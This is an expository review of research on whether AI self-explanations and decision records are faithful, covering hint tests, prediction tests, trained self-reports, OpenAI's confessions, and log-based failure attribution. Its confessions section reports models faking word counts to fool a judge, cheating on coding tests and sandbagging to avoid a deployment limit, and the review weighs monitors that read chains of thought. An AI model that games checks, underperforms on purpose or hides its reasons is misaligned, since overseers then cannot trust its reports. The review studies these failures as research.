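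Another of the study's figures looks wrong. To measure how much an explanation changed while the verdict stayed the same, the researchers computed (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two texts and runs from 1 for the same meaning to −1 for opposite meanings. They report values of 0.75 to 0.81, which imply similarities of −0.50 to −0.62. Two short explanations of the same verdict should normally have a positive similarity, as they do in the study's other experiments.

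In a more convincing experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and measured how far verdicts shifted toward it. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 9 to 14 points when the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It was at most 2 points when the judge first had to write notes with quoted evidence and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between the first two prompts may be noise.

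This suggests that a separate field for each criterion doesn't necessarily make a record more reliable, and that an agent should perhaps cite its evidence before giving a verdict. However, the judges that wrote evidence first also called most of the equivalent pairs a tie. That was correct for those pairs, but a refund agent has to either pay or refuse.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

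Mayne and colleagues start from what a good explanation should make possible. If it names the factors that decided a case, an observer who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. For each question, they picked a similar case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, first without the explanation of the first case and then with it. The measure is

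gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30% of the possible improvement.

The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Random variation in the models' answers limits the possible gain, but Qwen3-32B's gain of 35.6% was well below its maximum of 77.8%. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for questions about diabetes.

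Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve and kill the men. No one had planted a hint, but the explanation had left out the victims' gender, which changed the decision.

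Hong and Roth ran a related test with both human and AI observers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same approach to compare feature attributions put into words with models' own written reasons. Developers could also use this approach to decide what to store in a decision record.

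Any sensible explanation might improve predictions, even if the model has no special knowledge of its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Explanations from another family provided 88% to 95% of the original gain, depending on the model family being predicted.

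The remaining difference is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that models explain themselves without access to how they reached their answers. It isn't conclusive, because the models sometimes wrote the explanation before the answer. In those cases the explanation could have shaped the answer, which would make it informative without any introspection.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often explain their own choices by picking a cause that seems likely, as an onlooker would. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

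Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on altered inputs can measure the faithfulness of self-explanations. They cite the random variation and sensitivity to wording described earlier, and add that a model may ignore the input and answer from its general knowledge. For example, it may still predict a review's sentiment after a tester has removed every emotional word. They would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

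Their objections apply most strongly to tests that delete words. A planted hint adds text, and random variation would spread the changed answers across several options instead of moving 40 out of 100 to the one the hint favors. Mayne and colleagues used real cases from existing datasets, which avoids odd or incoherent inputs.

The same explanations can score very differently on hint tests and prediction tests. Suppose a refund agent decides 95 of 100 requests by the 30-day limit but refuses the other 5 because of notes on the customers' accounts, which it never mentions. Observers predict 80 of the decisions correctly without its explanations and 95 with them, which cuts their errors by 75%. If an engineer plants notes in test accounts, the disclosure rate is zero. The explanations are a good guide to the agent's usual behavior, but they would mislead anyone investigating one of those five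 refusals.

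## Training models to report their own reasons

Developers might be able to train the refund agent to mention the notes it leaves out of its explanations. They would need examples of correct explanations, but nobody knows the true reasons for most of a language model's decisions. Researchers have therefore worked with decisions whose reasons they can establish without asking the model, most simply by choosing the reasons themselves.

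### Hidden weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character took the option with the higher score:

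score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value on it, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. Suppose x runs from 0 to 1, and Macbeth gives square footage a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60. A condo with the most space and the highest ceilings then scores 20 points more than one with the least space and the lowest ceilings, so he chooses the first if the two are otherwise alike.

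The models learned from 50 example choices per character, and the examples never stated the weights. The models then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated well with the planted weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the models had mostly learned the preferences.

In separate conversations, the models considered more choices but reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. This is very close to filling in a "top inputs" field in a decision record, except that the researchers could check the answer. The models couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, because those weren't in the conversation. Common sense couldn't help either, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The kind of general-purpose explanation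 that worked almost as well as a model's own in Mayne and colleagues' prediction tests therefore wouldn't work here.

This invented example compares one character's actual and reported weights.

| Attribute | Weight estimated from choices | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Square footage | 80 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | −20 |
| Natural light | 40 | −10 |
| Quiet surroundings | −20 | 30 |
| Walkability | 10 | 40 |

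The correlation between the two columns is 0.60, but a field listing the report's top three inputs would contain square footage, walkability and quiet surroundings, and only square footage is actually in the top three. The report also gets the direction wrong for natural light and quiet surroundings. Correlation ignores scale too, so a report that gave every weight at half its true value would score 1.

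Plunkett and colleagues computed the correlation over all 100 characters. They then trained the models further on correct reports for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters with no planted preferences.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
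| Original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning to make the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Training GPT-4o on reports raised the correlation between its reported and actual weights from about 0.54 to 0.74. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation measured in people is about 0.80.

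The results for new characters are the best evidence that the training carries over to reasons nobody planted. But a model could use the same general knowledge both to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would buy and to explain that guess, and training may have made it better at turning that knowledge into numbers.

The task was also easier than filling in a real decision record. The prompt named the five attributes and asked for a weight for each, while a refund agent would have to select which inputs to mention and might leave out the account note. Because a character's weights were the same in every choice, a model could report the general rule correctly without identifying what led to any particular choice. The researchers also averaged ten reports per character, which suits a general rule, but an engineer investigating a single refusal needs the reasons for that refusal.

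### Good choices with poor reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with five open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and had them report the weights in JSON, a standard machine-readable format. After training, all five models chose well, but only the largest reported the planted weights accurately. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

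The largest model learned to follow the planted weights long before it could accurately report how it made its choices. At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, even though nobody had trained it on reports. A developer who tested only its choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed the much larger change in its reports.

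Google's Gemma 4 models showed a different pattern. In the runs where they learned to choose well, their reports were either good (0.8 or more, which only the 31-billion-parameter model reached) or poor (0.3 or less). An agent's success at its task is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its reason field, and developers would have to test that field separately each time they retrain the agent.

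Atkinson and colleagues suspect that accurate reports depend on where the model stores its preferences. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the later checkpoint of the 32-billion model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the stack than the first checkpoint did. Perhaps the parts of the model that put information into words can use only what reaches them early enough. To test this, the researchers used the 14-billion model, which had reported poorly after they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much better. When they trained only later layers, the correlation was near zero or negative.

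This result is encouraging because it suggests that developers could influence how accurate a model's reports are by changing how they train it. However, it comes from one simple task with linear preferences, and letting the model reason in writing may matter as much as the training method. In a single run, the 32-billion-parameter model's reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training when it could reason before replying.

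### Interpretability tools as ground truth

Planting reasons works only for decisions that researchers set up in advance. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead got the correct explanations from interpretability tools, which measure how a model's inputs and internal states affect its output.

The simplest tool was the erasure test. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and asked again. They recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. They worded the prompt containing the hint so that the answer changed about half the time. Then they trained a copy of the model to predict this result from the question, the hint and a description of what they would remove.

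A second tool, activation patching, alters the model's internal state. While the model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether this changed the answer from France, for example to Italy, and also trained the copy to predict the result. The table shows how often each model predicted the whole result correctly.

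| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Altering an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time when asked about removing a hint, which fits the many experiments in which models fail to mention hints. Training greatly improved its predictions. Predicting a copy of itself also helped, since Llama did much worse after the same training.

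Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. A simpler possibility is that a copy of Qwen works out how Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises this point about an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behavior. A model that simulates itself this way uses its own internals but doesn't need to know how they work.

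An engineer wouldn't mind how the model arrived at a correct prediction, but she can get the real result by removing the input and rerunning the agent. Asking the model would save time if she had dozens of inputs to test, but it would be wrong about one time in six. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases developers must always check these explanations with more rigorous methods.

The ground truth can be wrong as well. In a third task, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe what its internal features respond to. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The training labels came from a public database of automatically generated descriptions. By one measure, the trained model's descriptions were slightly better than the labels (45.1 against 43.3), because some labels were poor. A model trained on explanations from a faulty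 tool could also learn the tool's mistakes.

### Stored knowledge and internal states

Even an accurate report may not come from the process that made the decision. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to hunger, which you can feel but others have to infer from your face or words. It also describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Later work showed that the model was judging by the sentence's style, which any reader could have done.

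Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models seemed to predict labels computed from their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well or better. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

This objection doesn't apply to the hidden weights, which nobody could guess from the prompt, but another one does. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences without inspecting the choice itself. The report would then come from stored knowledge, much as someone can say "I always buy the cheapest one" without thinking back to yesterday's purchase. Such a report would be good enough as a general description of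 the agent, but it would fail to explain decisions that departed from the agent's usual rule, which are often the ones an engineer has to investigate.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct reports, produced "causal bypass", meaning that the reports were not caused by the internal state they were supposed to describe. Intervening on the model during training reduced the problem, probably because a report that ignores the internal state will be wrong when trainers change that state directly.

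Atkinson and colleagues looked for a way to tell whether a model's report and its decision have a common cause inside the model. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one accurately reported the weights behind its choices. The researchers scored how much each part of a model's newly trained parameters contributed to the choice and, separately, to the report. The similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

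The scores only estimate cause, so the researchers also tested them directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behavior returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of that behavior.

An auditor could use this test without understanding the report, which would be valuable when nobody knows the true reasons, but the test isn't ready for that use. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't classify a single model. When the researchers compared characters within one model, the correlation between the similarity and the accuracy of the reports was only 0.20. The test also requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have.

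The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed, which seems right. Training clearly makes some reports more accurate, but for most models it is still unclear whether the reports draw on the decision itself.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more limited kind of self-report, in which a model states whether it followed its instructions. After the model has answered, a system message (an instruction from the developer) asks it for a report with three parts:

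- The instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones.
- An analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them.
- Any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look right, although some of the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it marked the word-count objective as not met and noted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

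OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, in which it should admit any cheating. During training, one reward depends on the answer and a separate reward depends only on the honesty of the confession. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got for the answer and is also rewarded for honesty.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect this to work even if the automated judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Training on the test results then favors the trick. In its confession, the model might also fool the judge 50% of the time by denying the trick. But if it admits the trick, it can easily describe how it was done and point to the evidence, so the judge should accept an honest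 admission more than 50% of the time, which gives honesty the higher expected reward.

An OpenAI experiment supported this argument. A weak judge that was bad at counting words rewarded both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. However, word counts are easy to check once someone points out the mistake. If a model denies a subtle flaw in a long program, the judge would have to review the whole program to catch the lie, so a denial might usually succeed.

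Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be 11% if the model broke an instruction in 40% of cases, and 44% if it did so in 10%.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, its confessions became much more likely to name the objective it had failed to meet, whereas before training they had often expressed uncertainty.

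After training, the model's confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Under the test's prompt, a score above 50% would rule out deployment. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. For a decision record they are serious failures, because the confession omits the reason for what the model did.

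Confessions also did worse on tests of influence, such as whether a hint had affected an answer. An automated monitor that read confessions often performed worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions improved the result in some tests. Barak and colleagues note that being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily a violation, so a model might have nothing to confess. They add that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. The note on the refund customer's account could easily be one of those problems, unless the shop had told the agent to ignore such notes.

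One advantage of a separate report is that developers can train it without training the chain of thought. Rewarding the content of a rationale can teach a model to write acceptable reasons instead of true ones. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI's investigation into the effects of automated graders accidentally seeing chains of thought in some of its training.

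Training a model to confess could still affect its ordinary work, because both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its task. A shop could then add the adapter without retesting the agent's decisions.

OpenAI called its 2025 experiment a proof of concept. Barak and colleagues suggested adding confessions to all of the company's production training, because the judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved. This was still a plan in January 2026.

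Confessions probably work best when a model knows that it has done something wrong, which seems to be common when agents cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that in 454 of 467 cheating episodes on coding tests, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. But OpenAI found that almost all the violations its model failed to confess came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Many of the failures that engineers have to diagnose also come from confusion, including those that began with a false premise in Zhao and colleagues' coding runs. In the kettle case, the agent's confession would list the 30-day limit as an objective, mark it as met and cite the delivery date from the wrong order.

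## Locating the failed step in an agent's log

The engineer in the kettle case found the mistake by reading one log. A company with thousands of failed runs would want software to read the logs, and that software is usually another language model. How well it works depends partly on what the logs contain.

### Six checks on an airline agent

Feature attribution worked reasonably well on the job-advert classifier described earlier. Chaduvula and colleagues compared it with checks on execution traces, using a customer-service agent that searches for flights, rebooks passengers and cancels tickets. They organize both kinds of explanation in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which has three parts:

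- The explanation itself. For the classifier, this is a score for each word. For the agent, it is an account of the run that connects each piece of reasoning to the action that followed.
- The linked evidence. For the classifier, this is the advert, the predicted label and the model's confidence. For the agent, it is the customer's request, the arguments and results of the tool calls, and any changes to the agent's memory or plan.
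- Verification signals, which indicate how reliable the explanation is. For the classifier, the signal is whether the word scores stay stable when the advert changes slightly. For the agent, the signals are the results of checks on the trace and of replaying the run.

The kettle record has the first two parts. Its verification signals could include the harness's check that the cited documents exist. If the engineer ran an erasure test, they could also include the refusal rates with and without the arrival date. The packet is a sensible template, but Chaduvula and colleagues used it to organize their analysis and didn't test whether it helps anyone find a fault.

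For the checks, GPT-5 read the logs of 50 runs by an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each run, GPT-5 decided whether the agent had any of six problems, without access to the outcome.

| Problem | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an error or failed to recover from it | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Acted against the goal of the task | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Lost track of the situation | 52.6% | 19.4% |
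| Called a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |
| Chose an unsuitable tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Departed from its plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |

Losing track of the situation was the best warning sign of failure. Runs flagged for this succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for other runs. Incorrect tool calls were more common in the successful runs, and the researchers suggest that most of these were minor errors that the agent recovered from.

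GPT-5's reported flag rates, 52.6% for failed runs and 19.4% for successful ones, imply 19 failures and 31 successes (10 of 19 and 6 of 31). But the paper's table of overall results lists 22 failures and 28 successes, and neither percentage is possible with those totals. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, GPT-5 flagged 45% to 59% of the failed runs and 11% to 21% of the successful ones, depending on how many of those three it had flagged. It would still have flagged failed runs more often, so the discrepancy probably doesn't overturn the result.

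The small sample is a more serious problem. If the flag had nothing to do with the outcome, a gap as large as the reported one would still appear about 3% of the time. The researchers tried six checks, so the probability that at least one would reach that 3% level by chance is about 15%, if the checks are independent. The outcome of a run is also often clear from its log, so GPT-5 may have searched more thoroughly for problems in runs that seemed to be failing.

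Chaduvula and colleagues ran the same checks on a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4.1, which succeeded at 2 of 33 tasks. GPT-5 flagged an unsuitable choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. They call this a sparse but decisive kind of mistake. But there is a 29% chance that two runs picked at random from the 33 would both lack the flag.

The comparison with feature attribution is less direct than it sounds, because the researchers applied SHAP only to the airline agent's six flags and never varied what the agent itself had read, such as the passenger's message or a search result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attribution would fail if applied to the agent's inputs at a single step. Chaduvula and colleagues say that attribution scores for those inputs could be informative if the record also included the actions available at that step and the state of the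 task. In the kettle case, an engineer could use the scores to investigate why the agent looked up order 1182 instead of order 1240.

Each flag also applies to a whole run, so an engineer who learns that an agent lost track of the situation somewhere in 27 steps still has to find the step where it happened.

### Naming the agent and the step

Software for automated failure attribution receives the log of a failed run and must name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive mistake. A common starting point is Who&When, a set of 184 labeled failures that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The best scores in their experiments were 53.5% for naming the right agent and only 14.2% for naming the right step. The experiments used models that are now old, so current models may do better.

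Suppose the shop uses one agent to find orders and another to apply the refund policy. The policy agent refuses the kettle refund, so the failure becomes visible in its part of the log. A program that attributes a failure to the agent nearest to where it becomes visible would direct the engineer to the policy agent, which worked correctly. If the program identifies the order agent instead, she still has to find the faulty lookup among that agent's other steps.

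Researchers could also use logs of failed runs with known causes to test whether agents' stated reasoning helps a program find the failed step. They could delete the reasoning, leave the tool calls and results in place, and measure whether the program finds the right step less often. The reasoning would add nothing to the diagnosis if accuracy stayed the same, and would be making it worse if accuracy rose without it.

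One of the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated suggests when an agent's stated reasoning would help locate the failed step. The agent had to create a shared folder and began its command with "sudo", which runs commands with administrator rights. It got an error that sudo couldn't be found, meaning that the program wasn't installed. The agent wrote that it didn't seem to have sudo privileges. It then created the folder in the wrong place, under the administrator account's home directory, which suggests that it had administrator rights all along.

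Comparing the agent's sentence with the computer's reply reveals the false belief that led the agent to put a folder in the wrong place. The commands alone show only that the folder is misplaced. For this purpose, the sentence only has to state a belief that someone can compare with the log.

### How long errors stay hidden

Zhao and colleagues annotated 610 successful coding runs as well as the 1,184 failures described earlier, for 1,794 in total. The runs covered 89 tasks and used seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and chose the final labels. The annotators agreed well (0.78 to 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although seeing the same draft may have raised their agreement.

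The annotators also marked the point at which each failed run became unrecoverable, meaning that the agent made no correct recovery afterward. Nobody tested whether it could have. The median point was about step 12, between the decisive error at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16.

There was usually less time to recover than those medians suggest. In 39% of failed runs, the decisive error left no step in which to recover, and the median time to recover was one step. But 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps, so software that caught the error would have had time to stop the agent or call for help.

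To test whether software could do this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and predict whether each run was already unrecoverable. In one version it had only the task's name, and in the other it also had the task's main requirements. The table shows the share of unrecoverable runs it identified.

| Cause of the decisive error | With the task's name only | With its requirements too |
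|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in the agent's capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but in fewer than 9% of failures it raised one while the run could still be saved. For most failures, then, this kind of monitor can reduce wasted steps but can't prevent the failure.

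The requirements helped most with errors that look like normal work. If an agent has to write a program without a certain library but uses it anyway, nothing in the log looks wrong to a reader who doesn't know about the restriction. A harness can copy the user's requirements into the record with almost no extra work, as the office-work agents described earlier do with their goals and constraints. That information raised this monitor's detection rate by more than half.

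Successful and failed runs differed more in how the agents responded to errors than in the errors themselves. Agents made and corrected at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared in about three-quarters of both successful and failed runs. Agents responded to at least one such signal before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

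A check for ignored error messages therefore seems promising, and ordinary code could do part of it by looking for cases where a command fails and the agent doesn't change what it does next. However, GPT-5's check for missed errors flagged almost the same share of failed and successful airline runs. The two studies used different agents, tasks and definitions, so the airline result doesn't refute the other one, but it suggests that the check won't work everywhere.

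### Commitments without evidence

A program could also catch a false premise by checking what an agent takes as fact against the evidence in its log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method for doing this.

1. Software converts the log into a standard list of actions and results.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into separate requirements, such as finding a city's population.
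3. At each step, the model decides which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled and which ones the log supports. It has to point to the log entries behind each judgment.
4. Ordinary code discards any judgment whose pointer leads to a missing entry or one of the wrong type. It then labels each requirement.

Suppose an agent searches for a city's population and then uses a figure for it in a calculation. The calculation shows that the agent treats the population as settled. The log supports the agent's use of the figure if the search returned it, but if the search returned nothing, the agent has relied on the figure without evidence.

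| | The log contains evidence | The log contains no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats the requirement as settled | Grounded | Ungrounded |
| The agent treats it as open | Missed evidence | Genuine gap |

The full method has eight labels because it separates what the agent wrote (internal evidence) from what its tools returned (external evidence). This distinction is useful, but the method counts a commitment as consistent with the evidence even if all the evidence is internal. If an agent writes down a guess about an arena's capacity and then relies on it, the label might be "self-grounded". An auditor should probably treat that label as a warning, because the agent's own statement is the only support for the figure.

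Vineis and colleagues tested the method on question-answering agents that could search the web, read documents and run calculations. A person built the same kind of report by hand from the log for each of 32 runs. The method's reports matched an average of 81.6% of the handmade entries. When the researchers asked the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to write the whole report directly, the match was 6.1%.

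The scoring was strict, since one wrong status or pointer made a whole entry count as an error. The direct approach also required a small model to fill in a complicated format in one go, which a stronger model might do better. Still, the experiment is good evidence for dividing the work into small judgments and having code check the pointers.

The match was lower, at 64.4%, for eight logs from an outside collection called TRAIL. These logs contain mostly the agent's internal reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools. All eight were short, but the match on runs of that length was 90.2% and 79.4% for the other two agents. Stated reasoning may be harder to use as evidence than tool results, though this is only a tentative reading because there were just eight logs and they came from a different agent.

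The researchers also used a model to rate written explanations of the runs. Of 23 explanations that Gemini wrote directly from the log, a human evaluator rated 22% favorably overall, while the model rated 83% favorably. A model's favorable rating of a fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good. This gap is also a reason to be careful with GPT-5's labels for the airline runs, although GPT-5 was answering narrower questions.

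The judge did better when it could compare each explanation with the method's structured report. It rejected 14 of the 16 explanations that the human evaluator considered unfaithful to the log, but also about 20 of the 70 that the evaluator had accepted. An engineer could use such a judge to choose which explanations to read first, but not to make the final decision.

Vineis and colleagues didn't design the method mainly to find failures, and they didn't measure how often it finds the decisive step. It might catch the mistake of the coding agent that built a website in the wrong place, because nothing in the log showed that the agent had entered the right folder. But in their experiments, the model used the user's question to list all the requirements at the start. Such a list might include the finished website but leave out an intermediate condition like being in the right folder. The method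 does allow requirements to be added during a run.

It would probably miss the kettle mistake. The agent needed a delivery date and the order lookup returned one, so the agent's commitment would get the label "externally grounded" unless the requirement specified the broken kettle and the log showed that the customer had two.

### Models as root-cause analysts

Software operations teams already use language models to diagnose failures in ordinary computer systems. The visible problem in these systems can also be several steps from its cause. For example, a shop's payment page may be slow because the database it depends on runs on a machine that is out of memory, but the alerts might all come from the payment page.

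In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 300 recorded faults in two cloud systems. The models received the alerts and could look up how the system's components were connected. They had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming a faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it spread.

The best model, Qwen 3 32B, had the right component and type of fault among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on the easier system (random guessing would have scored 6%) and 9% on the harder one (0.4%). Its top hypothesis was right at most 31% of the time on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. These results are far below the 82% reported for Kuaishou's purpose-built system, though the faults and the scoring were different. All six models date from before 2026 and are small by current standards, so the exact scores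 are weak evidence of how well the best models do now.

The experiment also tested which kinds of data the models needed. Without measurements such as memory use, most models were 7 to 15 percentage points less accurate at finding the faulty component. Without the text logs, they were up to 13 points less accurate at identifying the type of fault. But removing the records of calls between services usually made the overall diagnosis slightly more accurate, so more logging can make a diagnosis worse if the model has to read all of it. Riddell and colleagues found that the call records were long and noisy, and that the models concentrated on them and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on.

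The researchers then looked for mistakes in the models' reasoning. They had required every tool call to include a reason as an argument, much like the reason field in the refund agent's record. GPT-5 searched the reasons, tool calls and other reasoning text from 3,073 diagnoses for 16 kinds of mistake. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its reports and largely agreed with them. On average, a diagnosis contained about five kinds of mistake.

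Four kinds went with much lower accuracy:

- The model settled on one hypothesis too early and neglected the alternatives.
- It repeated its plans or reasoning without making progress.
- It chose its evidence arbitrarily.
- It kept a belief after later evidence had contradicted it.

Each of these mistakes was associated with a drop in accuracy of at least 15 percentage points, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when the mistake occurred. For example, if models were right in 40% of cases without the mistake, they would be right in at most 22% with it.

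This suggests that stated reasoning can help software flag diagnoses that may be wrong, but the evidence is correlational. A hard case could produce both poor reasoning and a wrong answer. Correcting the reasoning might then not change the answer, as with some of the repaired reasoning in the SAVER experiments.

Diagnoses that included a weakly supported hypothesis, an apparent mistake, were more often correct. This is probably because the models had to give three hypotheses, so a model could put the right answer first and then add two weak guesses to fill the list. A required field can produce this kind of padding in any record. If the refund agent must always name three pieces of evidence, it may cite two that didn't matter.

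### Diagnosis reports at Westermo

Westermo, a Swedish company that makes network equipment, tests its devices every night. When a test fails, an engineer has to search the logs of several devices to find out whether the fault is in the product, the test software or the test setup. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg et al., 2026) describes an agent, built on GPT-5.4, that collects the logs and writes a structured report.

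| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The most likely cause of the failure |
| Confidence | How confident the agent is in that cause |
| Evidence | The log entries that support it |
| Reasoning steps | How the agent interpreted the entries |
| Next steps | What to check or repair |
| Assumptions | Conditions the agent didn't verify |
| Limitations | Missing information |

Six employees rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes. They repeatedly named the evidence field as one of the most valuable parts. It directed them to relevant log entries, which were useful even when the employees rejected the proposed cause. Some entries had incorrect times, which made them hard to find, and the employees wanted links that opened the right place in the log.

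The reasoning field was less popular. One participant said it felt slightly unnatural to read, since they probably couldn't explain their own reasoning steps. The group suggested hiding it at first, along with the assumptions and limitations. They preferred the next steps, which also showed them how the agent had understood the failure. They found the confidence value hard to interpret, and nobody had calibrated it, for example by checking whether diagnoses with high confidence were right more often.

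The participants also worried about reports that were convincing but wrong. One said that if a report described part of the log as normal, "you might not even think about looking there". People who read a model's diagnosis could therefore pick up the early fixation that Riddell and colleagues found in models. Listing the evidence before the proposed cause might reduce this risk, and participants preferred that order when investigating failures in the test software.

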